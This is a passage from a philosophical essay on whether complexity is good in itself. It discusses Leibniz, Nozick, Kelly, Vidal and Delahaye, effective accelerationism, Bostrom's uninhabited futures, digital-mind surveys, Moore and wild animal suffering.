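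Ties for the best outcome weaken the bound further. An AI that wants only orgasmium probably doesn't care how the leftover dust between the galaxies is arranged, so a huge number of outcomes may share the top score. If there are $T$ of them, specifying a particular one can take roughly $\log_2 T$ extra bits. The program in the proof always picks the first on its list, but a real AI would have no reason to. Most of the outcomes it might choose would have very high Kolmogorov complexity, and nearly all of that complexity would come from the arrangement of the dust.

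Chance can also make outcomes complex, because the bound applies to the best outcome, which real processes seldom reach. Much of the diversity of living things comes from accidents. If those accidents are truly random, they add bits to the description of life on Earth, whether or not they helped any organism reproduce.

Rearranging the inequality gives $K(U) \geq K(o^*) - K(S) - c$. So a complex outcome reveals a complex goal in one case, when the outcome is the best one for that goal, ties are settled by a simple rule, and the outcome takes many more bits to describe than the set of options. Nobody looking at an actual civilization could be confident that all these conditions hold. No similar inequality holds for logical depth, since a goal with a short description can require an enormous amount of computing.

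### Judging a future by its complexity

The length of a goal doesn't determine how complex the resulting world is. Arbital's happiness maximiser has a simple goal and produces a simple world. The goal "prove as many different theorems as possible" is equally short, but it would fill the universe with intricate machinery that might have nobody in it.

This undermines the argument from complexity to value in both directions. Someone who sees a monotonous future can't conclude that its makers had simple values, or that they lost what they cared about. In the first version of the example with five goods, each of the four small goods reaches 99.9 percent of its maximum. But a visitor who examined a thousand of the million units at random would have only about a one in four chance of finding any of them, so she would probably report that the universe was made of one thing.

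A defender of the necessity claim can answer that such a universe isn't simple. If the 276 units hold a rich civilization, the universe as a whole has at least about as much Kolmogorov complexity as that civilization. This is a fair answer, but the defender must then give up any version of the claim based on diversity, because the effective number of goods, weighted by resources, is only 1.003. The defender must also accept that 99.97 percent of a very good future could be arbitrarily monotonous.

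Dai's alien is weaker evidence against the necessity claim, because his universe may be good only by his own standards. One commenter observed that the complexity of value fits the view that value depends on what humans are like, whereas belief in moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes fits the view that value is simple. People who think value depends on what humans are like can say that orgasmium suits the alien but would be a catastrophe for them, while people who believe in such moral facts would have to ask whether the alien is right.

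Conversely, a complex future is poor evidence that anything people value has survived. The starships and fusion reactors that spread orgasmium would be just as impressive if they spread paperclips. One commenter imagined a button that turns everything into orgasmium without any starships, and remarked that most people don't value that sort of machinery for its own sake anyway. Someone who considers a universe of orgasmium a tragedy would hardly feel better about it just because it took superb engineering to create.

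## The case that complexity is good in itself

Philosophers who defend complexity as a final value usually mean variety unified by some order, which excludes random sequences such as coin flips. Most of them think that a world with more of this ordered variety is better whether or not anybody benefits.

### Leibniz on simple laws and a rich world

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that God chose the best of all possible worlds. In his view, this world is best because it is "the simplest in hypotheses and the richest in phenomena" (quoted in Kelly 2014, *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*). The hypotheses are the world's laws, and the phenomena are everything that happens under them. Leibniz compares God to an architect who makes the best use of his site and budget, and to an author who fits the most reality into the least space.

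Leibniz points out that some rule fits any arrangement. If someone scatters dots of ink on a page at random, a geometer can always find a line that runs through all of them, but people call the dots irregular when the rule for the line is extremely complicated. So he counts a world as orderly only if its rules are short. In modern terms, his best world has a low Kolmogorov complexity relative to how much it contains, and it is probably logically deep.

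Leibniz's standard also includes minds. In the passage Kelly quotes, he calls spirits the most perfect of all beings and says their perfections are the virtues. Near the end of the *Discourse*, he adds that God's first aim for the community of minds is to spread as much happiness in it as possible. People who borrow only the phrase about hypotheses and phenomena leave out minds, virtue and happiness.

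Leibniz is committed to the necessity claim at least for the best world, which has to be rich. He also accepts a form of the contribution claim, because if two worlds had equally simple laws and differed only in richness, God would choose the richer one. He doesn't need the sufficiency claim. He holds the first two because he thinks a perfect God would create nothing less than the best world, so he gives readers who doubt that God exists an attractive picture of a good world but little argument for it.

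### Nozick's degree of unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick tried to supply an argument, which John Danaher sets out in *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021). Nozick starts from value rankings, his term for judgements that one thing is better than another. People rank paintings that bring together varied forms and colours above monotonous ones. They rank human beings above worms, and Newton's theory above Kepler's because it explains more kinds of data. Nozick proposes that all these rankings reflect the degree to which a thing unifies diverse material, which he calls its organic unity. G. E. Moore had used the term for a different idea, that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

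Nozick gives no formula for organic unity, but he holds that if two things are equally unified, the one with more diverse material has more of it, and if they are equally diverse, the more tightly unified one has more. This is a version of the contribution claim that also counts order. He allows that other things, such as pleasure, may also be valuable. He would have been more than happy if organic unity explained 90 percent of the differences in value, and he thought 60 percent would be a good start.

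Danaher finds Nozick's evidence underwhelming, because Nozick cites a few sympathetic sources in his footnotes and doesn't engage with contrary views. He thinks Nozick is probably right about scientific theories but is less sure about art, since he prefers films with simple stories that raise a lot of questions. He also rejects using organic unity to rank human lives, because people surely differ in how much diversity they unify and he doesn't believe that some of them are worth less.

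The ranking of people above worms fits equally well with a theory that values minds, since a human being thinks, loves and makes plans, and a worm presumably doesn't. To tell the two theories apart, one would have to compare beings with equal minds and different degrees of organic unity. A man who has lost his appendix and spleen has slightly less diverse material to unify, and nobody thinks he is worth less than he was. Nozick could plausibly answer that the unity of a person's beliefs and plans matters far more than that of his organs, but this would make his theory depend on minds.

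Nozick recognises that evil can be very well organised. A concentration camp, for example, coordinates guards, trains, fences and records toward one end. He argues that the camp is merely an *organised* unity and has no value, because its purpose is to destroy organic unities. He is right that the camp has no value, but his reason is strange. If the guards tormented the prisoners for years but left their bodies and personalities intact, they would destroy much less organic unity, and the camp would still be an abomination.

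He does at least allow for things worse than nothing, since he treats disvalue as a force opposed to unity and not just a lack of it. But he doesn't tie either value or disvalue closely to how a life feels. He says an immoral man's existence is less valuable because of his immorality, "though he doesn't feel or care about it".

### Richness in nature

Environmental philosophers have a different reason to look for such a theory. Many people think a wilderness has worth of its own, apart from anything it does for humans. Peter Miller, in *Value as Richness* (1982), argues that most contemporary theories of value are about psychology and so can't easily account for this. He proposes a theory of value as richness, which he deliberately defines without reference to minds and means to cover human lives as well as forests.

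Kelly develops a similar theory and applies it to a rainforest, whose existence "makes for a better world, all other things being equal", even if it does people no good. This is almost word for word the contribution claim. But Kelly goes further and argues that only one property in the world has final value.

Suppose a certain amount of knowledge is worth twice as much as a certain amount of beauty. Someone who thinks knowledge and beauty are separate values has to accept this ratio without explanation, along with more unexplained ratios for every value she adds to her list. If both are valuable because of some third property, the ratio is explained by one having twice as much of that property as the other. Kelly compares this to nineteenth-century physics, when the forces of magnets, chemicals and friction seemed to have little in common except that they could balance one another. Physicists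 took this as a sign of something deeper, and by the middle of the twentieth century they had reduced all forces to four.

There is also a practical argument. A person who sees no value in ecosystems won't change her mind because an environmentalist adds them to a list of valuable things. She might if he showed her that they have the same property that makes people and paintings valuable.

These are decent reasons to look for a common property, but they don't show that it is richness. Kelly's first attempt to define richness follows Nozick:

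$$R = UV$$

Here $U$ is the unity of a thing and $V$ is its variety. A blank canvas has almost no variety and a canvas of random specks has almost no unity, so both score badly. But unity and variety seem to be opposites. A crowd is more unified if everyone in it has the same nationality and more varied if they have different ones. If they are opposites, raising $V$ lowers $U$ by the same factor, and the product never changes.

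Kelly repairs the formula with help from Leibniz, by measuring the unity of the *explanation* and the variety of the *explanandum*, which is the thing that needs explaining:

$$R = U_{\text{explanation}} \times V_{\text{explanandum}}$$

The explanation has to be a rule and not a history, because the Mona Lisa would be just as rich if it had come into existence by chance. In the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, so one short rule accounts for endless different numbers. Kelly's other example is James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, whose language matures as its hero grows up. Readers accept the changes of voice because they sense the rule behind them. A rule that every page must contain at least ten e's would not unify the book, even if the book obeyed it, because the rule explains nothing.

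Living things score well on this measure. A human body has more than two hundred types of cell, all built on the same principles from the same kinds of molecules. But the string of hash values that mattered to nobody also scores well, because a short rule generates it and it is about as varied as a string can be. By this measure, it should count as richer than Joyce's novel, whose rules are much longer and leave most of the words unexplained. Kelly could reply that variety counts only when somebody can take it in, but then the theory would depend on minds after all.

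If value and richness are the same thing, the sufficiency, contribution and necessity claims all follow, so a counterexample to any of them refutes the theory. The formula also never gives a negative score. A world of torment has some unity and variety, so it scores above zero, and the worst possible world would be an empty one.

The best reply is probably that suffering makes a life poorer in Kelly's sense. Someone in agony can't think about anything else, and a world of agony would contain little art, friendship or science. This is true of severe pain, but grief, guilt and jealousy can be as intricate as any joy, and novelists have written a great deal about them. Intense pleasure also crowds out thought. So richness and welfare overlap only partly, though the overlap may explain much of the theory's appeal.

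### The ethics of organized complexity

The most detailed modern defence is a 2019 chapter by Vidal and Delahaye. They want an ethics that any intelligent being, including robots and extraterrestrials, could adopt and use to assign a value to any object in the universe. They point out that an ethics concerned only with humans gives no basis for judging whether it would be bad to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life.

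Vidal and Delahaye choose logical depth, the measure based on computing time, after rejecting several alternatives, including Kolmogorov complexity, which is high for noise. Energy is a poor guide because making an aluminium ingot takes a lot of it, and the ingot is not especially complex. Meaningful information would be closer to what people care about, but it is very hard to define. Logical depth can be defined mathematically without reference to minds, which they count as an advantage. It also fits their idea that a thing has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. Pure noise has low logical depth, so the measure takes account of order to that extent.

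The first of three imperatives that follow is to *preserve* organised complexity, by protecting species and monuments and backing up data. Even things with no present use may deserve protection because they could become useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did when physicists needed it for relativity. Sometimes it is enough to preserve what a thing does. The loss of vacuum-tube computers matters little, for example, because newer computers do the same work.

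The second imperative is to *augment* organised complexity, and the third is to *recursively promote* whatever preserves and augments it. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates some complexity. Publishing a book about it makes the theorem less likely to be lost. Someone who founds a library protects the book, and someone who helps a government raise taxes for libraries protects it less directly. A library's alarm system has little depth of its own but is valuable because of what it guards.

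Anyone who wants to increase complexity across many people, countries or planets has to decide how to add it up. Vidal and Delahaye list five goals. The table applies them to two made-up groups of three planets. The first group has three copies of one civilization, each with a depth of 10 in some unit. The second has three unrelated civilizations with depths of 20, 6 and 1.

| Goal | What it maximises | Three copies | Three unrelated civilizations |
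|---|---|---|---|
| **Global** | Depth of everything taken together | About 10 | About 27 |
| **Additive** | Sum of the depths | 30 | 27 |
| **Egalitarian** | The smallest depth | 10 | 1 |
| **Elitist** | The largest depth | 10 | 20 |
| **Nashian** | Product of the depths | 1,000 | 120 |

The global figure for the unrelated civilizations is based on the assumption that computing all three together takes as long as computing them one after another. The figure for the copies is only about 10 because a program that has computed one civilization can print it twice more in little extra time.

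Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among the five. They say each has arguments in its favour, and that anyone who wants to maximise happiness faces the same choice. That is fair, but here the choice also determines whether copies count. Under the global goal, a second planet of people exactly like the first, living equally good lives, adds almost nothing, and destroying it would be almost harmless. Under the additive goal, the second planet counts in full, and the most efficient way to do good might be to copy one deep thing as many times as possible. That would produce a simple, optimised future, the kind people usually invoke complexity to argue against.

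### Copies, rare species and the blockchain

Their treatment of copies is sensible in ordinary cases. Burning one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than burning the last one. For the same reason, they give special importance to endangered species, whose complexity nobody could recover after extinction. They cite Noah, who promoted complexity as well as preserving it by saving a breeding pair of each kind. They add that spare copies can still be worth keeping because people build new things with them. Under the egalitarian goal, destroying a duplicate could also be bad because it leaves one place with less complexity.

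They also say that some data are so easy to reconstruct that they only take up space. Their example is the large tables of prime numbers that mathematicians published in the nineteenth century, which fast algorithms have since made unnecessary. This example doesn't fit their theory, because logical depth is a mathematical property of a string and doesn't change when someone discovers a faster algorithm. The faster algorithms changed only how much trouble the tables saved people, which is a matter of usefulness.

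Their remarks on Bitcoin have the same weakness. They call the blockchain a concrete link between logical depth and intrinsic value, but it shows only that depth can be useful, which could be true even if depth had no intrinsic value.

### Pain that damages nothing

Vidal and Delahaye expect a universal ethics to justify values that they say all societies share. They list murder, theft, rape and lying as bad, and health, friendship, freedom and equality as good. They can easily justify condemning murder, because it destroys a deep and unique structure. They say anything that hurts a person is also bad when it makes her less effective or damages her structural richness.

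They argue that pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, and so to preserve the organisms' complexity. They add that stress makes reproduction less likely and that happy people build better relationships. This is a convincing explanation of why pain exists. For example, pain makes a child who touches a hot stove pull her hand away before it is badly injured.

But some pain protects nothing, such as the pain people often feel where a lost arm used to be. On this theory, that pain is bad only to the extent that it causes some further harm, for instance by disturbing their sleep. This implies that curing a woman of such pain would do no good if she worked as well as ever, and might even be a loss if the pain led her to write deeper poems.

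Suppose a patient wakes during an operation, unable to move, and feels every cut. Afterwards a drug erases the memory. The operation succeeds, and she leaves the hospital in the same state as if the anaesthetic had worked. Someone who defends complexity as good in itself could say that the experience must have done some hidden damage, or that a society that tolerated such operations would become less creative. Both claims might be true, but most people would insist on the anaesthetic without knowing whether they were.

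The other way to handle the case is to say that pain is bad in itself. Vidal and Delahaye are unwilling to make happiness part of the foundation of their ethics, and if they accepted a second basic value, they would no longer have the single measure they set out to provide. They would have to say how much pain outweighs how much depth.

### Dictators and geniuses

Vidal and Delahaye ask how to compare a dictatorship with a democracy of about equal complexity. Their answer is to look at what each is likely to preserve and create. If totalitarian societies were better at this, "then they should be preferred". Vidal and Delahaye think democracies are better at it, because they seem much more favourable to diversity, art, science and human flourishing.

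To their credit, they accept this consequence openly. They may well be right about the dictatorships of the past, but their case against tyranny depends on tyrants being bad for culture. By their standard, a regime that kept everyone frightened but funded superb universities would be a better society than a free and contented one that produced less. They also include "the flourishing of people" among the things democracies favour. If they mean that people live well, they have appealed to something that logical depth doesn't measure.

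They make a similar adjustment for individuals. They concede that their ethics, strictly applied, seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They still recommend equal rights, because they think inequality would cause serious social and political problems and equality best suits democracy and social efficiency. Most people who believe in equality think the average person's life matters as much as the genius's even when equality is inconvenient.

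In their boldest passage, Vidal and Delahaye suggest that utilitarians could maximise organised complexity instead of human happiness. Value would then be the same thing as depth, so all three claims follow, as they do for Kelly. The civilization in which every good experience has become an equally bad one is about as deep as the original. If its people keep writing books and founding libraries, it also satisfies all three imperatives just as well.

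They also offer a more modest use for their theory, which is to describe why people value certain things. As a description, it explains a good deal about museums and nature reserves, and the case of the patient on the operating table is not an objection to it.

### Effective accelerationism

The popular version of the idea that the universe itself favours growing complexity comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants faster technological progress. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view of its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

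Effective accelerationists begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how life arose. In their account, matter rearranges itself to extract energy and utility from its surroundings, which helps it persist. They want civilization to follow the same tendency and become larger, smarter and better at capturing energy. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's manifesto, which describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands".

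So the founders mainly value growth in the capture and use of energy, and they value intelligence at least partly because it helps with that. They treat complexity as something that matter acquires along the way. The closest they come to a contribution claim is a claim about energy that includes intelligence but not any particular kind of experience. Vidal and Delahaye would object that energy use is a bad measure of complexity, as the aluminium ingot shows.

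Even if matter tends to organise itself to use more energy, it doesn't follow that using more energy is good. Dry forests tend to burn, but people still have good reason to put the fires out. Jezos and bayeslord also mention utility. If utility means whatever helps a system persist and spread, a galaxy of self-copying smelters would have plenty of it. If it means what is good for someone, their view depends on welfare, and the thermodynamics only describes one way to bring it about.

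## Testing the claim on complex worlds where nobody is conscious

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines a society far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children, because its economy achieves extraordinary things but nobody is there to benefit.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes much the same society and calls it uninhabited. He objects to the machines' lack of feeling rather than to their replacing people, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He also points out that people already withhold moral concern from some very complex things. A multinational corporation contains thousands of people and the arrangements between them, but hardly anyone thinks the corporation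 itself can be in pain, and people wind it up without remorse when it is no longer useful to anyone.

### How competition could remove consciousness

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to better things so far and will continue to. He asks how things could go wrong while life became steadily more complex, leaving aside futures in which complexity declines.

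His main scenario starts with *uploading*, the copying of a human mind into a computer. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standards spread. An upload who needs arithmetic only when she does her accounts can now rent it. Next she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out to those who rent. In the end, without anyone deciding to abolish consciousness, there may be no work left for a mind of the human kind, only for single modules and vast colonies of them.

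Bostrom gives two reasons why modern life is more relaxed than this. Very few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, though doing so would give them more descendants. People also reproduce slowly, so economies have long grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen. Uploads, by contrast, could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers within days. Their average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of existing, and anyone who spent part of it on poetry would make fewer copies.

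Even a small handicap matters under these conditions. Suppose an upload who keeps a complete conscious mind makes 1 percent fewer copies in each generation than an unconscious one. If the two types start in equal numbers, after 1,000 generations there are about 23,000 unconscious uploads for every conscious one, because $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.000043$. At one generation a day, that takes less than three years.

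Consciousness and play might survive as a form of display, though Bostrom doubts it. A peacock's tail is useless except to show that its owner is fit enough to carry it, and jokes and dancing may have evolved in a similar way. But much display in nature is for attracting mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor could also inspect an upload's abilities directly, just as a bank today judges a customer's wealth by her statements rather than her watch. And some wasteful displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

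In a second scenario the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive drudgery, because love, games and conversation no longer give an advantage. In his later book, Bostrom is less sure that such workers would be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, lists some of his considerations, including that employers would probably select minds that like to work and that some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury, would be absent.

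There are reasons to doubt the first scenario too. Bostrom allows that the most efficient bundle of modules might be about the size of a human mind. Unconscious workers controlled by conscious owners are just good machines, and become dangerous only if they start taking resources for themselves. If consciousness makes workers only 1 percent less efficient, a tax of about 1 percent on using unconscious workers would remove the disadvantage. Bostrom favours such a tax, but thinks it would work only under what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, since otherwise regions without the tax would outgrow the rest. The tax collectors would also need a way to tell who is conscious.

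### Discoveries that nobody enjoys

A complex world where nobody is conscious can also arise without competition. *Value is Fragile* describes an optimizer that has no rivals and makes discoveries nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a mind that *feels* as if it is making a great discovery, finding the perfect lover or helping a friend, but never does any of these things. That mind's future is repetitive, although it feels constantly new to the mind.

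Yudkowsky was unsure in 2009 that an unconscious optimizer could exist, but he and Soares make it their best guess in *Losing the Future* (2025), an online supplement to their book on superintelligence. They describe pleasure and pain as signals to repeat or not repeat an action, and as part of an old learning system on top of which deliberation later evolved. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose moves by estimating how likely they were to win. Making it seek pleasure instead would not have improved its chess. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most efficient decision-makers to do without pleasure and pain too, and therefore doubt that they would share anything as elaborate as human consciousness. They picture a future in which stars are enclosed in energy collectors for ten thousand light years around and nobody is happy about it.

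The comparison with Deep Blue shows that one narrow task doesn't require feelings. It is weaker evidence about minds that must learn almost everything. Engineers now train many AI systems with rewards, which are at least loosely similar to signals to repeat an action. The minds people build also don't have to be the most efficient ones possible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing, and that training might produce something like happiness by accident. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent. Their best point is that a feature of minds is unlikely to last into the distant future unless something wants it there for its own sake.

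### What an uninhabited society refutes

Bostrom doesn't claim that his scenarios will come true, but they only need to be possible to count against the sufficiency claim. This is because a society with no conscious members could keep building new kinds of machinery until it reached whatever level of complexity the claim requires.

The example of a civilization with every good experience reversed refutes the same claim, but only if a short rule could turn joy into torment. The example of Bostrom's society relies on a different assumption, that great complexity can exist without consciousness. Someone who rejects one of these assumptions might still accept the other.

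The example alone does not refute the contribution claim or the necessity claim. But many people find the uninhabited society worthless because they believe every world without consciousness has zero value. If they are right, a galaxy of elaborate unconscious machinery is no better than one of simple unconscious machinery, and the contribution claim is false. A defender can still say that complexity improves futures that contain conscious beings, which is a more plausible claim.

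### Whether so complex a society would have to be conscious

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that the uninhabited society is impossible, because anything so complex would be conscious. This is false on most of the measures of complexity. A library, for example, stays deep after all its readers have died, but nobody thinks it is conscious. So the defender has to limit the reply to complex *activity*, like that in a working brain or economy.

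Functionalism gives the reply some support. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She still talks and thinks as before. If consciousness required living cells, she would have to lose it during the replacement, while still insisting that she could taste her coffee. Most functionalists find this hard to believe and conclude that she is still conscious when the last neuron is gone.

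This is a good argument that Bostrom's first uploads would be conscious, since they keep the organisation of a human brain. It doesn't show that the later systems would be, because outsourcing one function after another destroys that organisation. Functionalists think consciousness depends on the right kind of organisation, and a system can be highly organised without having that kind. A functionalist might suspect that the whole market of modules is conscious, but she would need to show that it works like a mind in the relevant respects, not just that it is complex.

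Experts are quite confident that computers could be conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, but participants considered only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median participant put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, and the probability that somebody will ever create one at 73 percent. Only 8 of the 66 who answered the second question gave less than 50 percent. The median probability that somebody will create one was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent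 by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important. Even if the figures are right, they don't support the reply, because the participants estimated how likely it is that *some* computer system could be conscious, while the defender needs *every* sufficiently complex society to be. A few participants came closer to this, suggesting that intelligence beyond a certain level is by default enough for consciousness. Others thought that a superintelligence might have no reason to create digital minds. If there is a 10 percent chance that no computer can be conscious, there is at least a 10 percent chance that a civilization made up entirely of computers would have no conscious members, however complex it became.

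Participants also estimated how likely it is that the first digital mind will arrive before the first AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 percent, so most of them thought it likely that no machine would be conscious before one could do nearly all the work. The two might arrive together, though, and Caviola and Saad note that some answers may just reflect more confidence about when the capable machines will come.

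Theories of consciousness are unsettled. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, who wrote the research agenda *Digital Minds*, disagree about which ones are plausible, and agree only that it would be wrong to set the possibility of digital minds aside. A defender of the sufficiency claim would have to go much further and show that consciousness always accompanies great complexity and is always good for whoever has it.

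### Whether an empty world can be good

Someone could instead accept that nobody in such a world is conscious but deny that this makes it worthless. Vidal and Delahaye are committed to this answer, since logical depth doesn't depend on anyone being conscious. G. E. Moore gave its best-known defence in "Hedonism", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903).

Moore was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nothing seems good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". According to Sidgwick, nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. Moore replied that he did think it rational. He asks his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being will ever see either world.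 Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if people could do nothing better, they would have a duty to bring it about.

Many readers agree with him at first. But they have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and a sunset is more pleasant to picture than a heap of filth. Their preference may therefore be about the pictures rather than the unseen worlds.

Moore's comparison wouldn't help the defender of complexity much even if it succeeded. His worlds differ in beauty, and the ugly one may well be more complex, so somebody who valued complexity for its own sake might have to choose it. A real heap of filth is full of bacteria and fungi, which took billions of years to evolve, while a planet that never had life could have mountains under a moonlit, starry sky.

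Moore himself also conceded most of the point in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, where he writes that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of it. If complexity has the same sort of value, the uninhabited society is very slightly good, and the sufficiency claim is literally true but no longer gives much reason to want such a future. Bostrom thinks that even a future in which conscious beings survive would be a disaster if unconscious competitors took most of the resources, because the survivors could have done so much with those resources.

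Later Moore came round to the view that nothing has value without some pleasure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). He still rejected Sidgwick's conclusion that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. In the theory of *Principia Ethica*, if admiring a landscape has value $a$, and the landscape's existence has value $b$, then admiring a landscape that really exists has value

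$$a + b + c$$

where $c$ belongs to the whole and to neither part. Even if $b$ is zero, the landscape makes a difference through $c$. Complexity could matter in the same way, worth nothing by itself but able to improve the life of someone who explores it. That would leave the uninhabited society worthless and still explain why people care about how rich a world is.

Sidgwick's remarks on knowledge apply to Yudkowsky's optimizer. He says that knowledge can exist only in minds, and that people, judging by common sense, praise a science roughly in proportion to its usefulness or the pleasure it gives the curious. The optimizer's theorems are useful to nobody and satisfy nobody's curiosity. People who think the theorems have value anyway can side with the early Moore, but then they should say how much suffering, if any, they would accept for a few more theorems.

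### Who is there, and how anyone would know

A reader can test an argument for a complex future by asking who benefits. Suppose the future is a galaxy full of research stations. If the research gives billions of people longer and more interesting lives, the argument doesn't require the machines in the stations to feel anything. But if the machines themselves are supposed to benefit, the argument depends entirely on their being conscious, so it needs evidence that they are.

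A few philosophers would say that a machine with goals can benefit from achieving them even if it has no experiences. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted this, although Caviola and Saad think the arguments for it may deserve more attention than they got. Anyone who relies on the idea should say so, because it could mean that a society with no conscious beings still contains many beings that can benefit.

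The machines' claims to be conscious would not be enough to show that they are, because a company can train a system to be moving and persuasive whether or not it feels anything. Caviola and Saad's participants expected only a minority of systems without experience to systematically claim to have it, but even a small minority of a large population can be many systems. How a system works inside is better evidence. The case for consciousness is much stronger for an upload that copies the working of a whole brain than for a program that has learned from human writing to talk about its feelings. In Bostrom's scenario, an investigator would need a record of which modules the uploads had stopped running, and a theory of consciousness good enough to determine which of them mattered.

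## Testing the claim on complex worlds full of suffering

Much of the complexity of the living world consists of ways for animals to eat one another. Ichneumon wasps, for example, lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae slowly eat their hosts from the inside. If a wood has ten equally common insect species and a species of these wasps moves in and becomes as common as the rest, the effective number of species rises from 10 to 11, just as it would if the new species drank nectar instead.

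Ecosystems test the sufficiency claim without relying on imagined machines or on a short rule that turns every joy into torment. But people disagree about whether life in the wild is bad on balance.

### The arithmetic of early death

If a population is neither growing nor shrinking, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair lays a million eggs over a lifetime, then on average 999,998 do not live to breed. Many animals lay very large numbers of eggs. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, reproduces figures of about 8,500 eggs per spawning for the American lobster and 500,000 to 1,000,000 for the eastern oyster. Ng, an economist, thinks that an animal that avoids starvation and gets to mate probably has a life worth living, but that the far more numerous animals that starve or get eaten first in all probability do not.

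Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, argues that people overlook this because they picture large adult animals, such as elephants and tigers, when nearly all animals are small and die young. He works through the case of cod in the Gulf of Maine, assuming a million adults that lay two million eggs each. He gives each egg a one in ten chance of becoming a young fish, gives each young fish a one in ten chance of being able to feel, and supposes that it suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. One spawning still produces an expected 200 billion seconds of suffering, which is more than 6,000 years. (He counts every adult as an egg-layer. If half of them are male, the figure is about 3,200 years.)

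Horta deliberately chose low figures, but they don't establish his conclusion that suffering far outweighs happiness. Over the following year, the million adults live a total of a million years, or 100,000 expected years of conscious life if they too have a one in ten chance of being able to feel. Their happiness equals the suffering of the young if the average adult's year contains, on balance, the equivalent of 12 days of enjoyment as intense as that suffering. But if each young fish suffers for six minutes instead of ten seconds, the suffering outweighs the adults' happiness even if they enjoy every moment of the year. The result depends on how long and how badly very small animals suffer, which nobody knows precisely.

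### Whether evolution favours suffering

Ng had a second argument, which seemed to avoid the need for such measurements. He supposed that evolution uses enjoyment to reward success and suffering to punish failure, and that both cost the body resources. An animal's motivation depends on the difference between how success feels and how failure feels, so evolution should produce the largest difference it can for a given cost. Suppose that $n$ animals fail for each one that succeeds. Let $E(C_E)$ be the enjoyment that a successful animal gets at cost $C_E$, and $S(C_S)$ the suffering of a failing one at cost $C_S$. The best use of the budget satisfies

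$$n\,E'(C_E) = S'(C_S)$$

Since suffering uses resources $n$ times over, evolution produces less of it per animal. Ng described this as a kind of fairness between species, because animals that are more likely to fail suffer less when they do. He still thought that the number of failures would outweigh this reduction. He concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment if both follow the same curve, with diminishing returns. He called this the Buddhist Premise.

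Ng later helped to correct it. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, show that diminishing returns are not enough to guarantee the result. The table shows total suffering divided by total enjoyment, assuming that a cost of $C$ produces $C^\alpha$ units of either feeling. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives diminishing returns.

| $\alpha$ | 10 failures per success | 100 failures per success |
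|---|---|---|
| **1/4** | 4.6 | 21.5 |
| **1/2** | 1 | 1 |
| **3/4** | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, a higher death rate improves the balance because each failing animal suffers so much less. Nobody has measured the real curve, so Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone can't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. They also point out that the model would be less informative if feelings evolved mainly to regulate mood or focus attention. The post *How much do wild animals suffer* acknowledges that the correction doesn't show that wild animals are happy. The correction also doesn't affect Ng's simpler argument that a creature that starves soon after birth has had a bad life.

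One of their illustrations is weak evidence against the view that richer minds will have better lives. With a logarithmic curve, the balance shifts towards suffering as the budget for feelings grows, and they suggest that a larger budget may mean more intense experience. The evidence is weak because the result depends on a curve they chose as plausible.

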